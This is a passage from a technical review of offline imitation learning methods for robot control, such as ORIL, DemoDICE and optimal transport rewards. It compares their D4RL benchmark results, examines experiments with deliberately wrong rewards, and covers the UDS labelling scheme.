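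However, D4PG can work offline. When Wang and colleagues gave it true rewards, it scored 939 on Walker Walk, as good as CRR. But on Humanoid Run it scored 1, while plain cloning of the data scored 382. They suggest that ordinary algorithms work when the data covers a task's states and actions well, which is much easier for a body with few joints.

If off-policy GAIL also failed on tasks as easy as Walker Walk, the learned reward must have been part of the problem. A policy that can choose any action can exploit errors in both the reward and the critic. CRR limits this exploitation because at worst it copies the wrong recorded actions. Żołna and colleagues don't report results for each task, so this explanation is a guess.

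The other half of modularity, being able to replace the learner while keeping the reward, therefore looks much weaker. ORIL's labels can be used with any reinforcement learning algorithm, but some algorithms fail to learn from them. Ma and colleagues found the same problem when they trained TD3-BC on SMODICE's discriminator, even though TD3-BC is designed for offline data. A learner that copies recorded actions, such as CRR or IQL, is probably a better first choice.

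Details within one algorithm also affect performance. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* tuned CRR on data with true rewards and then removed one component at a time. Removing double Q-learning, which trains two critics and uses the lower value, reduced performance by 20.8%. The original CRR has a single critic. Removing layer normalisation, which keeps signals inside the network at a steady scale, reduced performance by 16.5%. These effects are about as large as ORIL's 18% lead over cloning on Slide, though the figures come from different experiments.

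### Is the pipeline too expensive?

Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, argue that the second stage isn't worth the computation it takes. They call ORIL "extremely expensive to run" because it solves offline reinforcement learning in an inner loop, and say that offline reinforcement learning is unstable and sensitive to its settings. Their method, DWBC, weights behavioural cloning by a classifier's output and has no value function.

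ORIL solves the offline reinforcement learning problem only once, so the description of an inner loop is wrong for it. Older methods of learning rewards from behaviour do have an inner loop, because they solve a full reinforcement learning problem after each change to the reward so that they can compare the resulting policy with the expert. ORIL's pseudocode has a single loop, and each pass makes one update to the classifier, one to the critic and one to the policy. The classifier's loss doesn't depend on the policy. Żołna and colleagues also report that training the reward first and labelling the data afterwards works about as well.

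ORIL is slower, however, because it must train a critic. In the version of the DWBC paper submitted to ICLR 2022, 250,000 training steps took 26 minutes for cloning, 52 minutes for DWBC and around four hours for ORIL. These tasks did not use images, so robot learning from cameras would take longer. Still, four hours on one graphics card is much less than the 44 hours of robot time needed to collect 8,000 episodes of 400 steps at the arm's 20 actions per second.

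The charge of instability is better supported. In that submission, ORIL's return on the half-cheetah ranged from 44 to 6,110 depending on the dataset, and in some runs it declined during training. By contrast, ORIL's scores varied little between runs in Żołna and colleagues' tests. The DWBC experiments may have put ORIL at a disadvantage, since the submission describes testing four values of DWBC's main weight to find the best performance but doesn't describe any tuning for ORIL. But if ORIL needs its own tuning to work, that supports the complaint about sensitivity.

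### Newer reward models for robots

*How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) reports that a discriminator still tends to develop a biased decision boundary when the supplementary data far outnumbers the demonstrations, and it adds a new regularisation term to the discriminator's objective. Like DWBC, it uses the discriminator to weight behavioural cloning, not as a reward.

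*Large Reward Models* (2026) trains vision-language models without contrasting two datasets. It uses successful or demonstration episodes from 24 sources, most of them recordings of real robots. It samples eleven evenly spaced frames from each episode and labels each frame by its position, from 0.0 for the first to 1.0 for the last. A completed insertion therefore gets a high label in every episode, which avoids the false negatives of ORIL's classifier. The labels have other errors, because they track time rather than progress. If an arm drops an object halfway through and picks it up again, the labels keep rising.

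A reward model of this kind is also more modular in principle than ORIL's, because it is meant to be reused on new tasks, whereas ORIL needs a new classifier for each one. *RoboReward* (2026) also aims for a general-purpose reward model for robots. But *Large Reward Models* generates rewards for robots that learn online, where the agent can try a highly rated action and discover that it doesn't work. An offline learner can't test actions this way, so success online wouldn't show that the same rewards are safe to use with a fixed dataset.

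Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, train a policy offline without learning a reward. Their method, PLARE, has a vision-language model compare pairs of recorded video segments and choose the one that better fits a written description of the task. It then trains the policy directly on these preferences with a supervised loss. On simulated manipulation tasks, PLARE matched or beat methods that use a vision-language model to generate rewards, and it also worked on a physical robot. PLARE isn't a direct imitation method like DemoDICE, because it doesn't train the policy to match an expert's behaviour, but its results suggest that a separate reward stage may not be necessary even with a powerful model to judge the data.

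## Optimal transport rewards: the head-to-head test against DemoDICE

Optimal transport reward labelling (OTR) scores each recorded step by how far it lies from a demonstration, instead of deriving the reward from a trained classifier as ORIL and DemoDICE do. Luo and colleagues ran IQL on the OTR-labelled data and compared the results with those of DemoDICE and ORIL on the same nine datasets.

### From distances to rewards

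Optimal transport, the theory behind SoftDICE's earth mover's distance, looks for the cheapest way to move mass from one arrangement to another. OTR spreads one unit of mass evenly over the $T$ states of an unlabelled episode and another unit over the $T'$ states of the demonstration. A cost matrix $C$ holds the distance $C_{ij}$ between every state $i$ of the episode and every state $j$ of the demonstration. A coupling $\mu$ is a plan that moves an amount $\mu_{ij}$ from $i$ to $j$, and the best plan solves

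$$\min_{\mu\ge 0}\;\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,\mu_{ij}\qquad\text{with}\qquad\sum_j\mu_{ij}=\frac{1}{T},\qquad\sum_i\mu_{ij}=\frac{1}{T'}.$$

The reward for state $i$ is minus what the best plan $\mu^*$ pays to move that state's mass:

$$r_i=-\sum_j C_{ij}\,\mu^*_{ij}.$$

Suppose the states are points on a line and the cost is the absolute distance between them. The demonstration visits 0 and then 1, and an unlabelled episode visits 0 and then 3. Each state carries half the mass. Moving 0 to 0 and 3 to 1 costs $0.5\times 0+0.5\times 2=1$, while moving 0 to 1 and 3 to 0 costs $0.5\times 1+0.5\times 3=2$. The first plan has the lower cost, so the episode's states 0 and 3 receive rewards of 0 and $-1$.

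An episode that stays at 0 for both steps is always at distance 0 from the nearest expert state, so a reward based on nearest neighbours would not penalise it. Under optimal transport, half of its mass still has to move to 1, so the agent receives a total reward of $-0.5$ for leaving out part of the demonstration.

The optimal transport reward doesn't penalize an agent for doing the parts in the wrong order. If the demonstration visits 0 and then 1, an episode that visits 1 and then 0 still matches it perfectly. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) illustrates the problem with an agent that travels anticlockwise when it should travel clockwise, and argues that matching single frames can't guarantee that an agent reaches every subgoal in sequence.

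The label for a state also depends on the rest of its episode. State 0 gets a reward of 0 in the first example, but in the second, OTR's solver would split the transport cost evenly, so each visit to state 0 would get $-0.25$. *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (2024) gives a similar case, in which two episodes begin with identical states and actions, but these receive different rewards because a later action differs. DemoDICE assigns each state-action pair a single log ratio, whereas OTR can give the same pair different labels, which IQL's value network then has to average.

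Distances do have an advantage over density ratios. If the first episode had gone to 10 instead of 3, its second reward would have been $-4.5$ instead of $-1$. The expert visits neither 3 nor 10, so an exact density ratio would be the same at both. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the main reason for using optimal transport, which measures how far apart two distributions are even when they don't overlap.

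In practice, Luo and colleagues use cosine distance, which compares the directions of two state vectors and ignores their lengths. (In one dimension it can't tell 1 from 3, which is why the example uses absolute distance.) They find the plan with Sinkhorn's algorithm, a fast iterative method for a slightly smoothed version of the problem. Finally they squash the rewards. For locomotion the formula is

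$$5\exp\!\left(\frac{5\,T\,r}{|\mathcal{A}|}\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of components in an action. The factor $T$ undoes the division of the mass into $T$ parts. On the hopper, whose actions have three components, a step whose matched expert states lie at an average distance of 0.1 gets 4.2, and one at distance 1 gets 0.9. The squashed rewards are always positive, so a hopper that stays upright for longer collects more of them, as it would with ORIL's.

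### The locomotion results

For each of the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, Luo and colleagues took the episode with the highest true return as the demonstration and discarded all the rewards. They ran every method with ten random seeds and scored the last ten evaluation episodes. For ORIL, they trained IQL instead of CRR on the classifier's rewards. They also trained IQL with UDS, a crude labelling scheme that keeps the demonstration's true rewards and gives every unlabelled step the lowest reward in the environment. For reference, the table includes IQL trained on the true rewards and behavioural cloning on the 10% of episodes with the highest true return.

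| Dataset | DemoDICE | UDS + IQL | ORIL + IQL | OTR + IQL | True reward + IQL | Cloning the best tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 42.5 | 42.4 | 49.0 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 42.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 55.1 | 54.5 | 47.0 | 78.7 | 66.2 | 56.9 |
| Walker, medium | 73.4 | 68.9 | 61.9 | 79.4 | 78.3 | 75.0 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-replay | 38.1 | 37.9 | 44.1 | 41.3 | 44.2 | 40.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 39.0 | 49.3 | 82.4 | 84.8 | 94.7 | 75.9 |
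| Walker, medium-replay | 52.2 | 17.7 | 76.3 | 66.0 | 73.8 | 62.5 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 85.8 | 63.0 | 87.5 | 89.6 | 86.7 | 92.9 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 92.3 | 53.9 | 29.7 | 93.2 | 91.5 | 110.9 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 106.9 | 107.5 | 110.6 | 109.3 | 109.6 | 109.0 |
| Total | 585.3 | 494.9 | 588.5 | 685.5 | 692.4 | 666.2 |

OTR's total is 100 points above DemoDICE's and 7 points below the total with true rewards. Based on the spread over seeds, the OTR, ORIL and DemoDICE totals each have a standard error of about seven or eight points. OTR's lead over DemoDICE is therefore too large to be seed noise, but the 3-point gap between ORIL and DemoDICE could easily be.

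The results also support the claim that OTR performs consistently across datasets. It scores at most 10 points below training with the true reward, whereas DemoDICE falls 56 points short on the hopper's medium-replay data and ORIL falls 62 short on the hopper's medium-expert data. OTR scores higher than DemoDICE on all nine datasets, though by less than four points on five of them. The hopper datasets account for 70 of the 100 points in OTR's total lead over DemoDICE.

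OTR did this with less information, since it compares only states while DemoDICE also uses the expert's actions. When Luo and colleagues added the actions to OTR's distance, its total with ten demonstrations fell from 694 to 679.

Cloning the best tenth of the episodes comes within 20 points of OTR without learning a reward or a value function. Choosing those episodes requires knowing the rewards, but the result shows how much of the total score a method could get by finding the good episodes.

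### What the split itself buys

UDS, ORIL and OTR are all two-stage pipelines with the same learner, and their totals range from 494.9 to 685.5. DemoDICE, the direct method, falls in the middle of that range, so separating the stages does not reliably help. A pipeline with poor reward labels scored 90 points lower than DemoDICE, and one with good labels scored 100 points higher.

The comparison between ORIL and DemoDICE is more informative because both get their reward from a classifier, though in slightly different forms. ORIL, unlike DemoDICE, separates reward learning from policy learning. Their total scores are tied, but they differ widely on some datasets, in both directions. On the hopper's medium-expert data, ORIL scores 29.7 and DemoDICE 92.3. On its medium-replay data, ORIL scores 82.4 and DemoDICE 39.0.

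The quality of the reward is therefore the better explanation for OTR's lead. It is the only explanation for OTR's lead over ORIL, because both methods use the same learner. Luo and colleagues plotted the returns computed from each method's reward labels against the true returns on the hopper medium dataset, and OTR's followed the true returns more closely than ORIL's. OTR scored 78.7 on that dataset and ORIL scored 47.0.

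It is less clear whether OTR's reward is better in general. Over the three hopper datasets OTR beats ORIL by 98 points, but over the six half-cheetah and walker datasets it is half a point behind. Results with a third reward, PWIL, suggest that the hopper's medium-expert dataset is a special case. PWIL is an older online method that also turns transport costs into rewards, but it uses a quick approximation of the transport plan. When Luo and colleagues ran it offline with IQL, ten demonstrations and expert actions, it beat the equivalent version of OTR on seven of the nine datasets. It still lost on the total, 638 to 679, because it scored 32.9 on the hopper's medium-expert data. ORIL failed on the same dataset, and even IQL with true rewards varies there by 14 points from run to run. Because the benchmark total depends so much on this one dataset, it is an unreliable way to rank the rewards.

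The better reward also doesn't depend much on optimal transport. Luo and colleagues replaced the best plan with a uniform one, which makes a state's cost its average distance from the whole demonstration. In the earlier example, the rewards for 0 and 3 would become $-0.25$ and $-1.25$. The nine scores then add up to 661, which is 24 points lower, and 15 of those points come from the hopper's medium-replay data. The uniform version would still beat DemoDICE by 76 points, so most of OTR's lead comes simply from measuring distance to the demonstration.

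A different group, Liu, He and colleagues (2023), also compared ORIL with DemoDICE in *CEIL*. They gave both methods 20 separately collected expert demonstrations and ran ORIL with TD3-BC. On the same nine datasets, the two methods were again roughly tied, with total scores of 491 for DemoDICE and 485 for ORIL. On three further datasets, for the four-legged ant, DemoDICE scored 263 and ORIL 140. That gap accounts for nearly all of DemoDICE's lead in the full total, 754.6 to 624.3.

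The failures on single datasets did not recur, however. This time ORIL did slightly better than DemoDICE on the hopper's medium-expert data, 72.7 to 65.4, and worse on its medium-replay data, 22.1 to 32.7. The failures seem to depend on the particular combination of reward, learner and demonstrations rather than on the family of methods.

Liu and colleagues also included ValueDICE, which totalled 547.5 and scored at most 3.2 on the half-cheetah. Their own method, CEIL, totalled 1,163.5. It belongs to neither family. It trains a policy that can reproduce any recorded trajectory from a short code, then searches for the code that best reproduces the expert's behaviour. The comparison omits an important baseline, plain cloning of the 20 demonstrations. On similar tasks, Li and colleagues came close to the expert's performance with regularised cloning of a single demonstration, so cloning might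 have scored higher than DemoDICE's 54.8 on the hopper's medium data.

### Ten demonstrations, mazes and robot hands

Luo and colleagues repeated the locomotion test with the ten best episodes of each dataset as demonstrations. OTR aligns each unlabelled episode with each demonstration in turn and keeps the reward labels with the highest total. Its score rose from 685.5 to 694.3, level with the score from training on the true reward. DemoDICE rose from 585.3 to 589.3, ORIL gained 30 points to 618.3, and UDS gained 81 to 575.8.

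Luo and colleagues present DemoDICE's small gain from additional demonstrations as a weakness. The small gain also means that DemoDICE is robust to scarce demonstrations, since with one demonstration it already does as well as it ever will on this data. The same is nearly true of OTR, so the two methods differ in how well they perform rather than in how many demonstrations they need.

OTR was also tested on two other groups of D4RL tasks, but only against IQL with true rewards, so these results don't show how it compares with DemoDICE or ORIL. On the six Antmaze datasets, OTR's total score was 384.0 with one demonstration and 398.2 with ten, compared with 378.0 for the true reward. On Adroit, where a robot hand handles objects, OTR's total was 122.2 with one demonstration and 118.8 with ten, compared with 118.1 for the true reward.

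The maze result is much stronger than the hand result. In later experiments, *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2025) lists plain cloning at 103 on the mazes, where OTR scores 385 in its runs, so the reward and learner clearly add something. On the hand tasks it lists cloning at 129 and OTR at 137. In Luo and colleagues' own results, 114 of OTR's 122 points on the hand tasks come from two pen-twirling datasets. On the other six datasets, the learned and true rewards both lead to scores close to zero, so the similar scores there aren't evidence that the learned reward is as good as the true one.

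### Weak points in the comparison

Choosing the demonstration by its true return makes the task easier than it would be in practice. The dataset is bound to contain the behaviour that the learner should imitate, recorded in full, which settles the question of coverage in advance. Luo and colleagues say they did this for ease of evaluation and that users would supply demonstrations separately. Every method had the same demonstrations, so the choice doesn't obviously favour OTR. But DemoDICE's nine scores add up to about 95 points fewer with Liu and colleagues' 20 separate demonstrations than with one taken from the data, and OTR might lose ground too. (The two groups' code and settings may differ as well.)

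The chosen episode is also not always expert. *SEABO* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) lists the score of the best episode in each dataset. It is 99.5 for hopper medium, but only 45.0 for half-cheetah medium and 42.4 for half-cheetah medium-replay. OTR's scores of 43.3 and 41.3 on the two half-cheetah datasets are therefore about as high as imitation can get. ORIL's 49.0 and 44.1 are higher than the demonstrations' own scores, which exact imitation would only match.

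Luo and colleagues ran DemoDICE in its original code and implemented the other methods themselves in a shared framework. Using the original code guards against re-implementation mistakes, but the methods' settings weren't chosen on equal terms. IQL used the settings its inventors recommend for D4RL, the benchmark in this test, which they chose with access to the true rewards. Kim and colleagues developed DemoDICE on mixtures of expert and random data, and Luo and colleagues describe no tuning of it for the medium datasets. One could call this unfair to DemoDICE, or see it as a benefit of modularity, since a pipeline can use a learner that others have already tuned.

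The runtimes aren't comparable. Luo and colleagues report 22 minutes for OTR with IQL and 100 for DemoDICE, but DemoDICE ran in PyTorch and OTR in JAX, which compiles the whole computation for the graphics card. The algorithms give no reason to expect a fivefold difference, since DemoDICE and IQL each train three kinds of network. The fair comparison is with ORIL, which also ran in JAX and took 30 minutes. OTR labels a million steps in about one minute on a single graphics card.

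Luo and colleagues also claim that OTR avoids the unstable minimax optimisation that GAIL and DemoDICE require. This is true of GAIL and would be true of ValueDICE, but it is wrong about DemoDICE, whose abstract presents reducing such a nested problem to a single convex one as a main contribution. In the three stages that Chu and colleagues describe, no part trains against another. DemoDICE can be unstable for other reasons, such as its exponential weights, but Luo and colleagues' experiments don't measure instability separately from the final scores.

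### Fitting the reward to the learner

OTR computes all its reward labels before IQL training starts, but the two stages are not independent, because Luo and colleagues adjusted the labels to suit IQL.

On locomotion tasks, IQL multiplies every reward by 1,000 and divides it by the difference between the best and worst episode returns in the dataset, so that the same training settings work for datasets of different quality. Luo and colleagues rescale OTR's reward labels the same way. The factor of 5 in front of the squashing formula therefore has no effect on these tasks, because it scales the rewards and the returns equally and cancels out.

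The 5 inside the exponential does matter, because it sets how sharply rewards fall with distance. Luo and colleagues replaced both numbers with 1 and concluded that OTR isn't sensitive to them. Yet with ten demonstrations, the score fell on all nine datasets, and the total dropped from 694 to 646. Changing the 5 therefore removed almost half of OTR's lead over DemoDICE, and a user without a simulator could not have tuned that constant.

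The maze rewards also needed a constant shift. IQL's inventors subtract 1 from every Antmaze reward, while Luo and colleagues subtract 2 because OTR's labels have a different range. A shift makes no difference when all episodes have the same length, but if reaching the goal ends the episode, it determines whether an agent gains or loses reward by taking longer. With OTR's maze labels, $5e^{Tr}-2$, a step's reward is positive when the average distance to its matched expert states is below 0.92 and negative when it is above. The user has to find a suitable shift for each combination of reward and learner.

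Luo and colleagues also trained TD3-BC on the same labels. With true rewards the two learners score almost the same, 692.4 for IQL and 692.3 for TD3-BC, but with OTR's labels IQL scores 685.5 and TD3-BC 656.9, so the labels suit IQL better. Most of TD3-BC's loss comes from the half-cheetah's medium-expert data and the walker's medium-replay data, where it scores about 18 points lower on each than with true rewards. Its total is still well above DemoDICE's, so OTR's labels mostly work with TD3-BC too.

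This lends some support to Luo and colleagues' caveat that the learner has to be chosen separately. Without true returns to compare, they would not have known that TD3-BC was the worse choice.

### Later runs by other groups

Dong and colleagues reran OTR with IQL, using Luo and colleagues' code and ten seeds. They changed the setup by normalising the states for every method, which they found made training more stable, and by averaging the last four evaluations instead of using only the final one. IQL scored 661.6 with OTR's rewards and 709.1 with the true reward. The gap is 47.5 points, compared with 7 in the original paper, so the claim that OTR matches the true reward on these tasks doesn't fully replicate.

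The whole gap comes from the three medium-replay datasets, where OTR totals 161 and the true reward totals 212. OTR's scores on the hopper and walker medium-replay datasets also varied by about 20 points between runs. The consistency across datasets that Luo and colleagues report seems to be weakest on medium-replay data.

Dong and colleagues tested how much of OTR is necessary. Their simplest alternative, Min-Dist, rewards a state based only on its distance to the nearest expert state. This rule can't penalize an episode for standing still at 0, but it did better than OTR on recorded data from running robots. Lyu and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with SEABO, which looks up the nearest expert transition (state, action and next state). The table lists the locomotion totals with one demonstration.

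| Source | Learner | True reward | OTR | Nearest expert data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | IQL | 692.4 | 685.5 | – |
| Luo and colleagues | TD3-BC | 692.3 | 656.9 | – |
| Lyu and colleagues | IQL | 692.4 | – | 713.3 |
| Lyu and colleagues | TD3-BC | 692.3 | – | 723.5 |
| Dong and colleagues | IQL | 709.1 | 661.6 | 679.3 |
| Dong and colleagues | ReBRAC, tuned | 796.2 | 752.5 | 758.1 |

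Compared with training on the true reward, TD3-BC scored 35 points lower with OTR's labels and 31 points higher with SEABO's. TD3-BC can therefore work well with a learned reward, but its performance depends on which one is used. Learned rewards can also exceed the scores obtained with the true reward, which are usually called oracle scores. With IQL on the hopper's medium data, SEABO and OTR both did so by more than 12 points.

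The last row of the table is the best evidence for the benefits of modularity. Replacing IQL with ReBRAC, a newer actor-critic algorithm that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, raised OTR's total by 91 points without any change to the reward. That gain is almost as large as OTR's original lead over DemoDICE. A direct method can't benefit as easily from a better learning algorithm.

ReBRAC is sensitive to how strongly it restrains the policy and the critic, so Dong and colleagues searched a grid of settings for each reward and reported results for the best one. The swap therefore wasn't fully modular. Choosing the best setting also requires running the trained policies and measuring their true returns, which offline learning doesn't allow.

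With ReBRAC, OTR is again 44 points short of the true reward. About 32 of those points come from the half-cheetah, where the demonstrations limit OTR's score. The best half-cheetah episodes score 45.0, 42.4 and 92.8 on the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert data. OTR with ReBRAC scores about the same, at 47.3, 46.2 and 92.2, while ReBRAC with true rewards scores 65.6, 51.0 and 101.1. A strong learner can improve on the best recording when it is trained on the true reward, but a reward for staying near the demonstration does little to encourage that. This limit hardly showed with IQL, which doesn't get much beyond the best half-cheetah recordings even with true rewards.

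Dong and colleagues also disagree with Luo's team about the effect of additional demonstrations. They tested IQL with one, five, ten and twenty demonstrations, using five seeds, and combined the scores from all their offline tasks. OTR and Min-Dist got worse as the number of demonstrations grew. They think this happens because a state can be close to several demonstrations at different stages of the task, which makes the reward less informative. The decline may also have a simpler cause. The demonstrations are the top episodes of each dataset, so the twentieth is worse than the first, and an episode needs to resemble only one of them to get good labels.

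Rewards that account for timing performed better. Seg-Match, another of Dong and colleagues' simple rules, compares each step only with expert states at the same relative point in the demonstration. It scored 708.7 with IQL and one demonstration, level with the true reward, and stayed competitive as demonstrations were added. TemporalOT, from *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, keeps the transport plan but forbids matches between distant time steps and compares short windows instead of single states. It scored 695.3. With tuned ReBRAC, all four distance rewards scored within seven points of one another.

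Zhu and colleagues describe several more successors in their survey. AILOT, for example, learns a representation of states and compares both the agent's current state and its state a few steps later with the expert's, so that a match depends on where the agent is heading. When these methods fail, according to the survey, the usual cause is a poor choice of distance or weak alignment in time. A better offline learner would not solve either problem.

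### The missing swap

OTR and DemoDICE use different rewards and different learners, so comparing the complete methods doesn't show how much each difference contributes. An experiment could separate the two effects by running IQL on DemoDICE's log ratios, and DemoDICE's value function and weighted cloning on OTR's labels. If OTR's labels raised DemoDICE's total from 585 to around 685, the reward would account for OTR's lead, and if the total barely changed, IQL would account for it.

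None of these groups compared optimal transport rewards directly with DemoDICE. Dong and colleagues came closest by testing four rewards with several learners, but none of the learners was a DICE method. Ma and colleagues used the same state discriminator for SMODICE and for ORIL with TD3-BC, which tests the effect of the learner but includes no distance reward.

PW-DICE, another method in Zhu and colleagues' survey, is a direct method that also uses distances. It minimises the transport cost between the learner's state occupancy and the expert's under the flow condition, then obtains the policy by weighted cloning, as DemoDICE does. With certain settings, it reduces to older DICE methods. A fair test of PW-DICE against OTR, with the same distance in both, would come close to isolating the effect of computing a reward before learning the policy.

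The crossed experiment would also have a problem with reward scale. DemoDICE's penalty has the right weight for the log ratio, but OTR's labels have no natural scale. Doubling the advantages would square the ratio between two of DemoDICE's cloning weights, turning 6.7 to 1 into 45 to 1, for example. The experimenter would have to pick a scale for the labels, and a bad choice could make a good reward look useless.

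## Simple controls: wrong rewards and cloning on selected data

OTR and IQL together score 685.5 on the nine locomotion datasets, but that total alone doesn't show how much the learned reward contributes. A simple check is to train IQL with rewards that contain no information about the task and measure how far the score falls.

### Training on wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran this check by training around 16,000 agents. They replaced the true reward at every step with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or its own negative, which penalises a hopper for staying upright and moving forward. They tested five offline algorithms on 15 D4RL locomotion datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark.

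The table shows results for two of the algorithms, IQL and ATAC, on the nine datasets from the OTR comparison, averaged over ten seeds. ATAC is an actor-critic method whose critic is trained to give the policy low values that still fit the data.

| Dataset | Cloning | ATAC, true | ATAC, zero | ATAC, negated | IQL, true | IQL, zero | IQL, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 91.5 | 57.4 | 53.1 | 63.0 |
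| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 48.1 | 61.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 53.6 | 104.2 | 106.4 | 90.4 | 109.2 | 52.8 | 94.5 |
| Walker, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 72.7 | 78.4 | 62.8 | 53.3 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 42.3 | 57.7 | 15.5 | 0.2 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 103.0 | 105.9 | 96.8 | 72.7 | 111.0 | 106.2 | 70.7 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 41.4 | 50.0 | 39.3 | 34.7 |
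| Half-cheetah, medium-replay | 35.9 | 47.4 | 33.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 | 36.1 | 18.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 94.8 | 56.5 | 37.9 |
| Total | 470.0 | 759.0 | 629.9 | 540.4 | 663.2 | 438.8 | 375.9 |

With zero rewards, ATAC scored 630, beating cloning by 160 points. That is also higher than the 585 for DemoDICE and the 589 for ORIL in Luo and colleagues' test, although ATAC had neither a reward nor a demonstration. With random rewards, it scored 618. The oddest result comes from a dataset outside the table, recorded from a hopper that acts at random, where ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward and 30.5 with the negated one.

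Two details of the set-up help the wrong rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues tuned each algorithm's caution settings separately for every dataset and kind of reward, using the true return, which a user without a simulator can't do. When training on wrong rewards, they also deleted the steps in which a hopper or walker falls. With the true reward and the same deletion, ATAC's score on the random hopper data rises from 5.6 to 18.8, so the deletion alone could explain about half of the gain seen with wrong rewards.

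### Pessimism and long episodes

The explanation involves both the algorithms and the data. Offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they put a low value on actions whose consequences the data doesn't show.

Suppose every reward is zero and the learner applies a penalty of 10 for reaching a state outside the data. One recorded action leads the hopper to fall three steps later, where the recording ends. With $\gamma=0.99$, that action is worth about $-10\times 0.99^3=-9.7$. Another recorded action comes 900 steps before the end of its episode, so it is worth about $-0.001$. The learner picks the second action, even though both have a reward of zero.

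Li, Misra and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. It produces good behaviour on the hopper and the walker because a fall ends the episode, so long episodes are mostly good ones. Episodes in the hopper's medium data last 457 steps on average. ATAC trained on zero rewards stays up for nearly all of the 1,000 steps allowed, compared with 808 when trained on the true reward. Behavioural cloning doesn't benefit in this way, because it copies a recorded action whether or not a fall followed.

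They also prove a general version. With labels $\tilde r$ and a dataset distribution $\mu$, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d^\pi(s,a)=0\ \text{ wherever }\ \mu(s,a)=0.$$

The reward labels hardly matter if every policy that satisfies the constraint is nearly optimal for the true task. Data from an optimal expert is the extreme case, since a policy can stay within that data only by acting like the expert. Offline reinforcement learning can therefore succeed with either a correct reward or favourable data.

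The effect fails where the constraint leaves room for bad behaviour. Half-cheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, so length carries no information, and on the medium-expert data ATAC's score falls from 91.5 to 46.4 without the true reward. Medium-replay data comes from many different policies, so a learner can stay within it in many ways. On the hopper medium-replay data, ATAC's score drops by 36 points with zero rewards and by 53 with negated rewards. More varied data thus raises the best score a learner could reach but makes the learner more dependent on a good reward.

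The effect of wrong rewards also depends on the algorithm. CQL lowers its value estimates for actions that are not in the data, and its score on the walker's medium data drops from 81.4 to 2.0 when the rewards are set to zero.

Li, Misra and colleagues saw the same pattern on Meta-World, where they recorded 10 scripted episodes and 100 noisy ones for each task. ATAC with wrong rewards generally matched or beat cloning, but CQL's success rate at opening a door fell from 82% to 7% with zero rewards. They had changed the environment so that reaching the goal ends the episode and counts as a state the agent can stay in forever. They point out that without this change, successes and failures have the same length and the data generally has no helpful bias.

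### What wrong rewards imply for OTR

IQL, the learner used for OTR's main results, responds differently from ATAC. If all rewards are zero, the only exact solution to its value equations is zero everywhere, so every recorded action gets the same weight and IQL becomes plain cloning. The scores support this, with 53.1 against 53.3 on the hopper's medium data and 36.1 against 35.9 on the half-cheetah's medium-replay data.

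This makes zero-reward IQL a useful baseline for judging OTR. On the three half-cheetah datasets, where agents gain nothing by merely surviving, IQL's scores total 132 with zero rewards. With OTR's reward labels, they totalled 174 in Luo and colleagues' runs. Most of the difference comes from the medium-expert data, where the labels help IQL separate the expert half from the rest.

The hopper results are less clear. OTR's labels are positive and the data still includes the falls, so the hopper is rewarded just for staying upright. A constant reward of 1 per step would have the same effect. OTR's three hopper scores add up to 257, while ATAC reached 266 with zero rewards, so learning not to fall might account for much of OTR's result. Most of OTR's lead over DemoDICE also comes from the hopper.

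Running IQL with a constant positive reward and the falls left in would settle this. The random rewards are similar, since they are always positive, but deleting the falls removes the penalty for falling. The deletion also hurts IQL when it has the *true* reward, cutting its total on the six hopper and walker datasets from 475 to 195. That is below the 268 to 307 that IQL gets with wrong rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues suspect that value training becomes less stable when no episode has a marked end. Whatever the cause, the treatment of episode endings can affect IQL's score more than the reward does.

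### UDS: the minimum reward for unlabelled data

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately use a wrong reward. Their method, unlabelled data sharing (UDS), gives unlabelled steps the minimum reward, which they take to be zero.

Let $f(s,a)$ be the share of a pair's recorded copies that have true labels. The other copies have reward zero, so the pair's average reward in the data is $f(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. This is harmless if a random tenth of the data is labelled, because every average is then a tenth of the true reward and the ranking of policies stays the same. The ranking can change when $f$ varies across pairs. For example, an action worth 1 with 5% of its copies labelled averages 0.05, while one worth 0.4 with half its copies labelled averages 0.2, so the learner prefers the worse action.

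Yu, Kumar and colleagues derive a performance bound that weighs this bias against the benefit of having more data. Besides uniformly chosen labels, they identify two favourable conditions:

- The labelled data is good and the unlabelled data is poor, so a reward of zero is nearly right. Large amounts of *good* unlabelled data can also help, because the learner then improves on a better average policy.
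- The task is long and labelled data is scarce. The error from small samples grows with the square of the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, whereas the error from wrong labels grows only in proportion to it. At $\gamma=0.99$, those factors are 10,000 and 100.

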